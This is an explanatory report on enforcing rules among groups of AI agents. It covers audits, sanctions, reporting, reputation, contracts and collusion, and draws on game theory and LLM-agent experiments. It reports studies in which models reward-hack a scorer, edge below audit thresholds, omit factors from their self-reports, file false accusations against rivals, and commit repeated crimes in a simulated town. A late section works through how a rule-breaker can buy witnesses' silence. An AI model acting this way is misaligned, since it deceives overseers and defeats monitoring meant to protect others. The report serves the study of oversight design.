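Suppose ten partners share their output equally, and the last hour each one works adds 100 to output but takes effort worth 100 to that partner. A partner who skips the hour avoids that effort and loses only 10 in pay. To deter this, the partner's pay would have to fall by 100. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of notes on the proof, explains that everyone's pay must fall by that much because nobody knows who shirked. Total pay would then drop by 1,000, while output drops by only 100. A team that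 always distributes exactly what it produces cannot cut pay by more than output falls, whatever formula it uses.

The remedy is to let some of the output leave the team. Each partner receives a fixed payment if output reaches the target and nothing otherwise, so any single partner who shirks loses the whole payment. But someone outside the team has to take the forfeited output, or the team has to destroy it. Holmstrom sees this as a reason for firms to have an owner who isn't a worker. In a network of agents, the equivalent would be a deposit that goes to an outsider when the group misses its target.

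*Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that the threat does not generally produce the ideal effort when members dislike risk. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) finds that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones if the employer sees only joint output. *Teams and Tournaments in Relational Contracts* (Kvaløy and Olsen, 2013) also finds that efficiency falls as a team grows, though it may rise if the members' outputs are negatively correlated.

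*Joint Production in Teams* extends Holmstrom's problem to several measures of output. When each agent makes a single effort choice, the condition for an efficient scheme that distributes all the output is generally n/(n − 1) < m, where n is the number of agents and m the number of measures. Two measures are therefore enough for any team of three or more. In a large repeated game with independent noise, however, two measures of fixed precision are subject to Sugaya and Wolitzky's limit.

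The second problem with group punishment comes from accidents. Suppose that 1,000 agents each fail by accident in 1 per cent of periods, so that about ten fail in a typical period, and that a deliberate breach always counts as a failure. The group punishes everyone when failures exceed a threshold. The penalty has to be large enough that one agent's effect on the chance of punishment outweighs its gain from a breach:

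| Agents | Punish everyone if failures exceed | Chance of this if all try to comply | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain | Average cost per compliant agent per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 42% | 8 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.15% | 570 | 0.85 |
| 10,000 | 214 | less than 10⁻²³ | about 10²³ | 0.86 |

The last column is the chance of punishment times the penalty, again as a multiple of the gain. With the threshold at 10, the penalty is moderate, but the group is punished so often that cooperation may not be worthwhile. Raising the threshold to 20 makes undeserved punishment rare, but one agent's behavior then rarely determines whether the group is punished, so the penalty must be much larger. With ten times as many agents, keeping the expected loss to compliant agents at about the same level requires a penalty too large for any group to impose.

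Sugaya and Wolitzky prove more generally that if rewards and punishments always move all agents' payoffs together, cooperation is impossible in a large group unless the average length of play grows exponentially with N. Better monitoring does not remove this requirement, because the group still decides only whether to punish everyone. If the group instead audits agents at random and sanctions the individual culprit, the required length grows only slightly faster than N. Targeted sanctions are therefore worth having even when the group can check very few of its members.

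Real organisations seem to follow this pattern. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe a government-permitted cartel of more than 7,000 maple syrup producers in Quebec. The cartel monitors each member's sales, and if a producer breaks the rules, it can search the premises, impound the syrup and eventually seize the farm. It does not threaten to start a price war. This example illustrates the pattern but does not test it, and Sugaya and Wolitzky call for experiments that compare targeted with collective sanctions in large groups.

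### False alarms

Targeted sanctions require the group to identify the culprit, and an audit can be wrong. If 10 of 1,000 agents break a rule, an auditor that detects 95 per cent of culprits and wrongly flags 2 per cent of compliant agents will flag, on average, 9.5 culprits and 19.8 compliant agents. About two thirds of the agents it flags have done nothing wrong, despite its low error rates.

Current auditors do worse than that. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a language model that reads the logs of AI agents and looks for harmful actions. It flagged 81.5 per cent of the harmful logs and 11.8 per cent of the harmless ones. A cheaper version, in which a preliminary filter decides what the model has to read, flagged 72.8 and 5.9 per cent. If the same rates applied to the group of 1,000, the results would be:

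| Auditor | Culprits flagged | Compliant agents flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 2% false alarms | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| Language model with filter | 7.3 | 58.4 | 11% |
| Language model alone | 8.2 | 116.8 | 7% |

A second audit of the flagged agents helps if its errors are independent of the first audit's. With the rates in the first row, it would leave 9.0 culprits and 0.4 compliant agents flagged, so about 96 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct. Running the same model twice on the same log would probably repeat many of the same mistakes. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends a similar graduated response, in which a weak suspicion leads to closer scrutiny, a stronger one to restrictions on communication, and only a well-supported finding to a sanction.

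False alarms also change the incentives. Let q be the probability of an audit, d the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate, G the gain from a breach and S the sanction. A breach raises an agent's chance of a sanction from qf to qd, so compliance pays when

q(d − f)S ≥ G.

The smallest sanction that deters is G/(q(d − f)). At that level, a compliant agent loses on average

qfS = G × f/(d − f)

per period through false alarms. The audit rate q has cancelled out. Auditing less often and punishing more harshly leaves this average loss unchanged, but concentrates it on a few unlucky agents. With 95 per cent detection and 2 per cent false alarms, the loss is about 2 per cent of G. With the error rates of the language-model auditor it is 17 per cent, or 9 per cent for the version with a filter.

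A group cannot raise penalties without limit, because compliant agents are sometimes penalised too. If it audits 1 per cent of agents per period with the better auditor, the sanction must be at least 108 times the gain from a breach. For the threat to be credible, every agent needs a deposit of that size, and a compliant agent will lose it about once in 5,000 periods. Raising the sanction above the minimum increases compliant agents' expected losses in proportion. If those losses exceed what they gain by taking part, they leave, and the group keeps those with more to gain from cheating.

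### How often to audit and how hard to punish

Inspection games model the choice between audits and penalties. An inspector with limited resources faces someone who may break a rule, and each chooses with the other's choice in mind. The field grew out of arms-control problems in the 1960s and later spread to accounting, insurance and environmental monitoring (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection games*, 2002). In *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992), when timing does not matter to the players, the inspector can determine which test to use from only the overall probabilities of two errors, a false alarm and a missed violation.

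The simplest calculation assumes that inspections are chosen at random. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an auditor who checks 8 of an organisation's 20 controls and detects a fault in a checked control with probability 0.8. The chance of catching a particular fault is 0.8 × 8/20 = 0.32 in one audit and 1 − 0.68³ ≈ 0.686 over three annual audits. The same formula applies to a group of agents if old breaches remain visible in the record and each audit uses a new random sample.

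Penalties have a surprising effect when the auditor also responds to incentives. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model an AI system that solves problems and another that decides whether to audit each answer. The solver gains Ω by misbehaving and loses L if an audit catches it. The auditor earns R for catching misbehaviour, pays a cost c for each audit, and pays an extra cost F if the audited answer was fine. If Ω is smaller than L and R is larger than c, neither side can settle on a fixed action in equilibrium. Both choose at random, with

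probability of an audit = Ω/L

probability of compliance = (R − c)/(R + F).

Let Ω = 1, L = 4, R = 10, c = 1 and F = 0. The auditor then checks 25 per cent of answers, and the solver complies 90 per cent of the time. Doubling the penalty L halves the audit rate to 12.5 per cent but leaves compliance at 90 per cent, because compliance depends on the auditor's payoffs. If the solver complied more often, the auditor would lose more from auditing than it gained, so it would stop, and the solver would again benefit from misbehaving. If the auditor also loses F = 2 whenever it audits a compliant solver, compliance falls to 75 per cent.

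Agarwal and colleagues add that learning agents will not generally settle at this equilibrium, so they adjust the rewards of both systems during training. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the adjustment reduced false answers to programming problems by up to 52 per cent.

An auditor that can commit in advance avoids the problem. In the example above, it could announce that it will check 26 per cent of answers whatever happens. The expected loss from misbehaving would then be 0.26 × 4 = 1.04, slightly more than the gain of 1, so a rational solver would always comply. Because the auditor would never find a violation, it would be tempted to skip the checks. A program that selects agents by a public random draw and audits them automatically could make the promise credible.

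*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies this kind of commitment with a large population of agents who claim benefits and may lie about their circumstances. The auditor sets a probability of checking each type of claim, and needs fewer checks when the penalty is larger relative to the payment. The paper mentions Chinese fines of five to ten times the turnover from an unlicensed export. If the exporter would otherwise earn nothing, a tenfold fine deters the export when the chance of an audit is at least 10 per cent, and a fivefold fine does so when the chance is at least 20 per cent.

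Within this model, Das and colleagues prove that a higher penalty can only benefit the auditor and society. This result depends on error-free audits, under which an honest claimant never pays the penalty, and it no longer follows if the auditor sometimes flags innocent agents. Das and colleagues also show that, under certain assumptions, an auditor gains nothing by adapting its audit rates to the claims it receives instead of fixing them in advance.

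### Evidence from language models

In Gary Becker's theory of crime, a rare heavy fine deters as well as a frequent light one if the expected fine is the same. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this on small language models during training. An automatic scorer rewarded the models' answers, and the models learned to exploit its weaknesses, for example by inventing details. The researchers audited a random share of answers, replacing the score with one from two larger, more reliable scorers and fining any answer that the first scorer had overrated by more than a set amount.

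Frequent audits with light fines worked better than rare audits with heavy fines, which were barely better than no audits. When Wang and colleagues raised the audit rate from 2 to 20 per cent and kept the expected fine constant, the resulting model's win rate, as scored by independent judges, was about 4 percentage points higher. Part of this advantage may not come from deterrence, because each audit also gave the model a more accurate score to learn from. The result concerns models that adapt through training, and an agent that reads about a penalty and weighs it might respond differently.

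The same study compared random audits with audits aimed at answers whose scores looked suspicious. Per audit, random selection was as effective as targeting. Targeting is also vulnerable because agents can learn the rule. The researchers found slightly more answers than expected just below the score that triggered a targeted audit, which they interpret as a first sign of evasion.

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found a related effect when models had to report which factors had influenced their answers. If the chance of an audit depended on what a model reported, the model could gain by leaving factors out. A simulated rational agent did this, but became truthful again when the auditor added a minimum audit rate that did not depend on the report. Real models reacted strongly when the prompt explained these incentives, and more weakly when they had to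 learn them over several rounds.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, varied how often an auditor checks and how much it checks. Two agents running on GPT-4.1 played a trader and a risk manager. In each episode, the trader proposed a trade, knowing whether its purpose was to reduce risk or to speculate, and the risk manager had to approve or reject it. About half the episodes were ambiguous, meaning the trade obeyed the rules but came within 8 per cent of a limit.

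The trader submitted only the trade in one condition. In the other, it added a short explanation and claims that a program could check, covering its intention, two risk limits and its confidence. The risk manager audited a proposal with probability q and checked up to four claims. Each setting ran for 200 episodes and was repeated with five random seeds. The trader earned 1 for an approved trade and lost 2 if an audit exposed a violation.

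With checkable claims, the risk manager approved more than 96 per cent of the ambiguous trades at every audit rate. Without them, it approved about 9 per cent when it never audited and none when it always did. Combined payoffs in the ambiguous episodes followed the same pattern:

| Probability of an audit | Payoff with checkable claims | Payoff without claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 1.61 | 0.13 |
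| 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.54 | −0.07 |

Much of this gap follows from the rules of the experiment, which told the risk manager to reject unclear proposals that came without checkable claims. The results on safety say more about deterrence. In these runs, fewer than 1 per cent of approved trades broke the rules, whatever the audit rate. The researchers then held the audit rate at 0.3 and varied the payoffs and the number of claims checked:

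| Setting | Audits that found a problem | Approved trades that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 1, penalty 2 | 20% | 0.2% |
| Gain 2, penalty 1 | 20% | 0.4% |
| Gain 1, penalty 4 | 17% | 0.0% |
| One claim checked | 0% | 0.6% |
| Two claims checked | 22% | 1.2% |
| Four claims checked | 26% | 1.0% |

Bańka and Chudziak's formula does not seem to support their conclusion that the threat of an occasional spot check is enough to keep the trader honest. Ignoring the cost of writing the explanation, cheating has no expected gain only when the probability of detection is at least V/(V + L), where V is the gain and L the penalty. That threshold is one third for the standard payoffs and two thirds for a gain of 2 and a penalty of 1. An audit rate of 0.3 is below both, so a trader interested only in its payoff would have cheated in both cases. The trader they tested hardly ever got a bad trade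 approved in any setting, including the one without audits.

Something other than the audits therefore kept bad approvals low, perhaps the model's training, the wording of the prompt or the risk manager's caution. Unless agents often break the rules when nobody checks, an experiment can't show that audits deter them. This experiment also had just two agents, who met once per episode, and its audits never made a mistake. It leaves open whether a fixed number of audits deters less as the group grows, as the theory predicts.

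## Who reports and punishes a breach, and whether agents respond

Many breaches become known only if an agent that noticed them reports them, and a report has no effect unless somebody punishes the breach. Reporting and punishing take time or money and can provoke retaliation, while the whole group shares the benefit. An agent may therefore keep the rules itself but leave enforcement to others, which economists call second-order free-riding.

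The temptation not to report grows with the size of the group. In the earlier public goods example with a thousand players, one free-rider lowers each other player's payoff by only 0.0015 per period. If a report stopped the free-rider for good, the others would together gain about 150 at δ = 0.99, but the reporter's share would be only 0.15. An agent that loses 1 by filing the report will therefore not file it.

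### The volunteer's dilemma

A breach can go unreported even when each witness would rather report it alone than have nobody report it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this problem in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose N agents witness a breach. If at least one of them reports it, all N gain b each, but every agent that reports loses c, which is smaller than b. A witness that expects another to report would therefore rather stay silent.

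Suppose the witnesses cannot coordinate, and each stays silent with the same probability s. In equilibrium, reporting and silence must be equally attractive. Reporting yields b − c for certain, and silence yields b unless the other N − 1 witnesses are silent too:

b − c = b(1 − s^(N−1)).

Solving for s gives s = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)), so the probability that nobody reports is

**s^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).**

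The table shows the results when the burden of reporting is a fifth of the benefit. The last column shows the results if each witness instead has a 30 per cent chance of reporting, however many others there are.

| Witnesses | Chance that a given witness reports | Chance that nobody reports | Chance that nobody reports, at a fixed 30% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 49% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% | 34% |
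| 10 | 16% | 17% | 3% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% | almost 0 |

More witnesses therefore help only if they do not rely on one another. A developer could program an agent to report every breach it sees, which would put it in the last column, but its owner would then bear the burden of reporting for everyone else.

Another solution is to appoint one witness in advance, for example by a public random draw. The appointed witness knows that nobody else will report, so it gains b − c by reporting. But a single witness may be faulty or open to bribery.

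A group can also reward agents for helping to enforce the rules, but this gives them a reason to accuse the innocent. Benso's proof of the folk theorem for networks had to address this problem because its strategy rewards players after a punishment. The proof uses a communication protocol in which false accusations cannot mislead the group, but it takes up to 119 periods for everyone in a ring of ten agents to learn who broke the rule, and up to 19,109 in a ring of a hundred.

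### Strangers and their records

Victims who have nobody to report to can still punish by changing their own behaviour. Michihiro Kandori in 1992 and Glenn Ellison in 1994 studied groups whose members meet in random pairs and do not recognise one another. A player who suffers a defection begins to defect, its later partners do the same, and the defection eventually reaches the original culprit. The number of defectors roughly doubles each period at first, so about half the group is defecting after ten periods in a group of a thousand, and after about twenty in a group of a million.

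The threat can keep everyone cooperating, but it punishes the whole group for one breach. It also has a second-order problem, because a cheated player may prefer to keep cooperating in order to slow the breakdown. Ellison showed that temporary punishments can overcome this problem and still work when there is a little noise.

This contagion fails when the population is so large that a culprit will almost never meet anyone connected to an earlier victim. Pei (2024) explains in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* that players then need some information about a partner's past. Pei asks what happens if players can delete entries from their own records, as when restaurants bribe customers to remove bad reviews.

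An agent that can erase the latest entry can always keep its present record, so its prospects never have to get worse. It will cooperate only if doing so improves its prospects by enough to repay the cost, and there is a limit to how far they can improve. Pei's proof implies that over its whole life, an agent cooperates on average at most

(R/c) × δ/(1 − δ)

times, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, c is now the smallest cost of cooperating in one period, and δ combines the agent's patience with its chance of surviving to the next period.

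With prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, R is 5 and c is 1. An agent that values the next period's payoff at 0.99 of this period's will cooperate fewer than 500 times, which is less than 5 per cent of a life of 10,000 periods and less than 0.5 per cent of a life of 100,000. Longer lives almost eliminate cooperation here, although they usually help it in repeated games.

With these payoffs, some cooperation is possible at intermediate lifespans. Pei constructs an equilibrium in which newcomers cooperate with established players to earn that status themselves, and established players always defect. If players live too long, too many of them are established for the status to be worth earning.

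Pei's theorem applies only if a record hides how often its owner has played. A hash chain reveals this because its entries are numbered, so a missing entry leaves a visible gap. To benefit from this, a group has to log every interaction, including those that nobody comments on.

### Punishment by people and by language models

People often pay to punish others even when they gain nothing from it, as Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed in public goods experiments published in 2000 and 2002. Contributions usually declined over time, but rose when players could pay to reduce one another's earnings, even among strangers who would not meet again. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) described fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that communities had managed for generations. The monitors were typically users or answered to them, and first offenders received only small penalties.

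Punishment can do more harm than good when it relies on inaccurate information. In a 2010 experiment by Kristoffel Grechenig, Andreas Nicklisch and Christian Thöni, players punished readily even when they had only inaccurate reports of what others had contributed. When the reports contained substantial noise, punishment did not produce high contributions and left the group worse off than having no punishment.

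A 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues let people choose in each round between a group that could punish and reward its members and one that could not. By the final rounds, 93 per cent had chosen the group with sanctions, and free-riding had almost disappeared. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the design with seven copies of a language model playing 15 rounds. Each agent could contribute up to 20 tokens per round. It could also spend one token to reward another agent with one token, or to punish it by taking away three.

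| Players | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Llama contributed as much as people did but hardly ever punished. This is weak evidence that sanctions kept it cooperating, because a reward in this game only transfers one token. Two agents that reward each other lose nothing, whereas every punishment destroys four tokens. o1-mini mostly avoided the group with sanctions and contributed five tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of its decisions.

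The researchers concluded that models trained to reason at length are worse at cooperating. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the contrast may not hold for later ones. When Tewolde and colleagues tested newer models in single games, models with and without such reasoning nearly always defected.

### Sanctions in the simulated town

Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested reporting and punishment in the first three studies of their simulated town. In some runs of Study 1, they had agents sign every action but enforced no rules. Three such runs averaged 8.7 crimes, compared with 12.3 in three runs without signatures. Individual runs ranged from 0 to 33 crimes, so the averages don't show a clear difference. Nothing in the town used the signatures, so agents had no reason to fear them.

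Study 2 added penalties. A victim or witness could report a crime, and the engine penalised the culprit if the report was proven. In one condition, the engine accepted a genuine report as proven with a probability taken from police statistics in New South Wales, such as 30 per cent for a punch and 49 per cent for intimidation. In the other, it looked up the signed record of the crime, so it could prove every genuine report.

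Agents in Study 2 had to walk to the police station to report a crime. In Study 3 they could report from anywhere, and the share of crimes reported rose from 16 to 32 per cent with uncertain proof and from 4 to 33 per cent with signed proof. The effort of reporting therefore seems to matter to these agents, as the volunteer's dilemma assumes.

One agent, Anchor, committed about 90% of the crimes, so the table shows the other nine agents separately. Each row covers five runs, which lasted three simulated days in Study 2 and two in Study 3.

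| Condition | All crimes | Crimes by the other nine agents | Reports | Reports proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Study 2, uncertain proof | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Study 2, signed proof | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Study 3, uncertain proof | 154 | 28 | 50 | 21 |
| Study 3, signed proof | 118 | 11 | 39 | 36 |

In Study 3, signed proof raised the share of reports that were proven from 42 to 92 per cent. This increase follows from the simulation's rules, which set the probability of proof in both conditions.

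Sanctions did not stop Anchor, which received 54 of the 57 sanctions in Study 3. The median gap between a penalty and the sanctioned agent's next offence was one simulated hour. After eight sanctions, the same agent committed no further crime, but seven of those came in the last two hours of a run. Fines do little to deter an agent that isn't trying to avoid losing what they take away. Anchor's profile included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict.

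The other nine agents committed fewer crimes when punishment was more certain, as deterrence predicts. But the wording of the prompts alone may have caused this, since agents in one condition read that a reported crime "may be proven" and agents in the other read that it "is always proven". In Study 2 with signed proof, the agents filed only 11 reports in five runs, so most of them had little chance to experience sanctions.

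Hyland-Wood and colleagues attribute the fall in crime between Study 3's two conditions to the other nine agents, whose crimes fell from 28 to 11. Subtracting these from the totals shows that Anchor's crimes also fell, from 126 to 107. With five runs per condition and large differences between runs, either change could be due to chance.

The sanctions were also slightly too weak to deter an agent that weighed gains against losses. An act of intimidation, the most common crime, earned 80 points of Influence, which raised the agent's pay for work. A proven report cost 210. If r is the share of crimes reported and v the share of reports proven, crime stops paying when

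r × v × 210 ≥ 80, or r × v ≥ 0.38.

If proof is certain, agents must therefore report at least 38 per cent of crimes to make crime unprofitable. They reported about 33 per cent, so the expected penalty was 69. They would have to report 78 per cent if the chance of proof were 49 per cent, as it was for intimidation in the other condition. With certain proof and the observed report rate, a penalty of 245 would have made crime unprofitable, though it would probably have made little difference to Anchor.

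Some agents also attacked those who had reported them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues counted 28 and 33 such crimes in the two enforcement conditions of Study 2, and 15 and 17 in Study 3. The counts do not show whether culprits attacked reporters more often than they attacked other agents. If reporting does attract attacks, a public record makes reporting riskier by revealing who filed the complaint.

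### False reports

Making it easier to report a breach also makes it easier to make false accusations. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied this in three simulated competitions: marketers on social media, chatbots competing for users, and boats fishing in a shared lake. In each, half the agents were well behaved and half were bad. They made some bad agents by prompting and others by training a model on insecure code and bad advice unrelated to the competitions. In the simplest version, any report removed the accused agent for the rest of the run.

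The specially trained bad agents filed many false reports against rival marketers and chatbots, although nobody had trained or told them to. Good agents then disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing competition, the same bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that a marketer benefits from removing any rival, whereas a fishing boat benefits most from removing boats that overfish. Reports may therefore be more reliable when the breach harms the reporter.

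The rate of false reports did not change noticeably when the number of marketers or chatbots rose from 16 to 64. This does not settle whether honest witnesses in larger groups leave reporting to one another, as the volunteer's dilemma predicts.

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four remedies. The first has a small language model check each report before anyone is removed. The second also removes the reporter if the check fails. The other two give each reporter a reliability score and check an accusation only when the accusers' combined scores reach 2/3. In the strictest version, the score is

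(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where v is the number of the agent's reports that passed a check, f is the number that failed, and k sets how heavily failures count. A new agent starts at 2/3, so its first report is enough to trigger a check. With k = 3, one false report cuts the score to 1/3, and the agent needs six accurate reports to restore it. After two false reports, it needs eighteen. The milder version counts every failure the same as a success.

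The researchers scored each mechanism by how well it removed rule-breakers while sparing the rest. Random removal scores 1, and higher is better. These are the results for the specially trained bad agents:

| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check each report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
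| Reliability score, equal weights | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reliability score, escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing false reporters did worse than chance among chatbots, because honest agents sometimes made mistakes and so did the checker. The escalating score came first or second in eleven of the twelve combinations of competition and type of bad agent. Under this score, an honest agent could survive a mistake, while one that lied repeatedly was gradually ignored.

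These scores measure whether the right agents are removed, not whether the threat of removal improves anyone's behaviour. But unlike a fine, removal also stops an agent like Anchor that does not respond to penalties. It works only if the agent cannot return under a new name.

### Contracts, mediators and courts

Some mechanisms need no volunteers, because the platform enforces the agents' agreements automatically. With a contract, agents agree in advance on payments that depend on what each does. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose each player must pay the other 3 for defecting. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 2 instead of 5, less than the 3 from cooperating. Cooperating against a defector earns 3 instead of 0, more than the 1 from mutual defection. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

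A mediator is a program to which agents can hand over their decision. It might cooperate on behalf of everyone who delegates if all of them do, and defect otherwise. Tewolde and colleagues compared both mechanisms with repetition and with reputation, where agents meet a new partner each round and see its past actions. Agents proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on them. On the scale where 0 means universal defection and 1 full cooperation, the average scores were:

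| Mechanism | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with the histories of earlier partners | 0.23 |
| Reputation, with the partner's own history only | 0.32 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

In theory, all these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation, although reputation may need the longer histories, which help observers distinguish a player that cheated from one that defected to punish a cheat. Otherwise, an agent that punishes on behalf of others damages its own reputation. Yet the models did worse with the longer histories. They defected against 80 to 100 per cent of partners that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

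These results suggest that making past actions visible is not enough if agents do not know how to use the information. Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediators are easier to understand, and that reputation might work better if agents could first agree on how to judge one another. Tewolde also stresses that the experiment compared particular versions of each mechanism. Its games had only two or three players, so it provides little evidence of how the ranking changes with group size.

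Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, ran a larger test in a market where 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 could produce and barter three goods. An agent could break a deal by taking the other side's goods and delivering nothing. After every 50 rounds, the researchers added programs that always cheated, until there were 16. The table gives the average honest agent's total payoff over 200 rounds and over the first 50, before any cheating programs were added.

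| Mechanism | All 200 rounds | First 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator that guarantees delivery | 1,556 | 359 |
| Agents choose their trading partners | 1,352 | 339 |
| Automatic regulator with warnings, fines and suspensions | 1,288 | 318 |
| Messages only | 1,209 | 318 |
| Contracts | 1,130 | 271 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 | 283 |
| Court that acts on complaints | 852 | 206 |
| Agents pay to punish others | 685 | 189 |

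The two mechanisms at the bottom rely on agents to file complaints or pay for punishments. Ng and Shen conclude that each agent left this work to the others, and that the filing fee discouraged complaints. That cannot be the whole explanation, because agents who simply ignored the court and the punishments should have earned about as much as with messages only, and they earned far less, even before the cheats arrived. A victim with a valid complaint also had a reason to file it, since the fee was 1 and the compensation 3.

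Ng and Shen ran each mechanism only once, so part of the ranking may be chance. Another result suggests how much outcomes can vary. When they replaced the simple cheats in the mediated market with language models told to cause damage, honest agents ended up 14 per cent better off under the first version of the instructions and 13 per cent worse off under the strongest.

Contracts did best in the small games but did worse than messages alone in the market. Agents had to propose, review and sign each contract, and they completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 without any mechanism. They also breached 21 per cent of the contracts that came due, despite the penalty. Using the mediator took one extra action and no fee, and agents used it for 58 per cent of their trades.

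### Where prevention can replace deterrence

The mediator prevents breaches instead of punishing them, as does the filter in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town. In eight runs across Studies 1 and 2, the filter refused all 124 attempted crimes, 109 of them by Anchor. These refusals did not depend on anyone reporting Anchor or on Anchor caring about penalties. Prevention therefore avoids most of the difficulties of deterrence for rules that a program can check in advance, provided that the agents can trust whoever runs the check. They could not in Study 4, where the host cheated.

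The filter has to cover every way of doing the same harm. In some runs of Study 1, it allowed a limited number of each crime, and agents in one run began punching one another after they had used up their allowance of intimidation. A broad filter can also block useful work. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite CaMeL, a system that restricts what an agent may do so that hidden instructions in a document or web page cannot misdirect it. Agents using CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 per cent without any defence. The researchers did not measure this loss of useful work in the town, where the four forbidden tools served only to commit crimes.

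A mediator can guarantee that goods arrive, but not that advice is good or work is careful. It also cannot judge messages, which the most damaging attackers in Ng and Shen's market relied on heavily. They would cite a real trade between two honest agents and claim that one of them was saving its best prices for somebody else. Agents could use the public ledger to confirm the trade, but not the accusation. In the 50 rounds after the first attackers arrived, honest agents traded with one another 28.5 per cent less than they had when facing the simple cheats.

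## When several agents break the rules together

An ordinary equilibrium rules out only breaches that an agent would commit alone, so two agents that change their strategies together may still gain. Ben-Porath and Kahneman's two witnesses, for example, would not lie alone but could agree to tell the same lie. Some guarantees for language-model agents also cover only changes by a single agent. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) focuses on whether any single agent would prefer to join another team, which is easy to verify, and not on whether several agents would prefer to leave together.

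### The price of a witness

Suppose a breach earns the culprit 4, but the culprit pays a fine of 6 if anyone reports it. The first witness to report earns a reward of 1. With one witness, the culprit has no reason to break the rule alone, because the witness would report it and the culprit would end up with 4 − 6 = −2.

The witness gives up 1 by staying silent, and the breach is worth 4 to the culprit, so both are better off if the culprit pays the witness between 1 and 4 for its silence. With a payment of 2.5, the culprit keeps 1.5, and the witness gets 1.5 more than it would by reporting.

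If the two agree on a price before the breach, raising the fine from 6 to 60 does not change this range. If they bargain only afterwards, the fine matters because the culprit would pay up to 6 to escape a fine of 6. A witness that demands more than 4 turns the breach into a loss for the culprit, and a culprit that foresees this will follow the rule.

Additional witnesses make silence more expensive. Each of them could report and collect the reward, so each must receive at least 1. With w independent witnesses, a reward r and a gain G, the breach pays only if

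w × r < G.

With three witnesses, the culprit must pay at least 3 for their silence and can keep at most 1, and with four, the culprit can keep nothing. A reward of 4 for a single witness would also leave the culprit with nothing, but a larger reward makes false accusations more attractive.

Rewarding only the first report keeps the agents from profiting by staging a breach and reporting it themselves. If each of the four witnesses earned 1 for reporting, the five agents would collect 4 from the breach and 4 in rewards, and pay a fine of 6, leaving a profit of 2 to share.

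### Which joint deviations count

Robert Aumann proposed a stronger test in 1959. In a strong Nash equilibrium, no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together while everyone else's strategies stay the same. Compliance in the bribery example fails this test even with four witnesses. The culprit and the witnesses could all commit to silence and split the 4 equally, so each would get 0.8 instead of the nothing they earn when nobody breaks the rule.

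That deal would not last unless something bound its members to it, because a witness promised 0.8 could earn 1 by reporting. Moreno and Wooders (1996) argue that Aumann's test is too strong because it requires an agreement to withstand even deviations that would not last. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, proposed an alternative for players who can talk freely but cannot make binding commitments. A coalition-proof equilibrium has to withstand only self-enforcing deviations, meaning those from which no smaller group of the members would make a further self-enforcing deviation. Four independent witnesses are enough to pass this test.

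With fewer than four, the result depends on how the culprit pays. A witness paid in advance can still report, and a culprit that promises to pay later can refuse. An automatic contract solves this problem by releasing the payment once the deadline for reports has passed. Contracts can help culprits as well as honest agents to cooperate.

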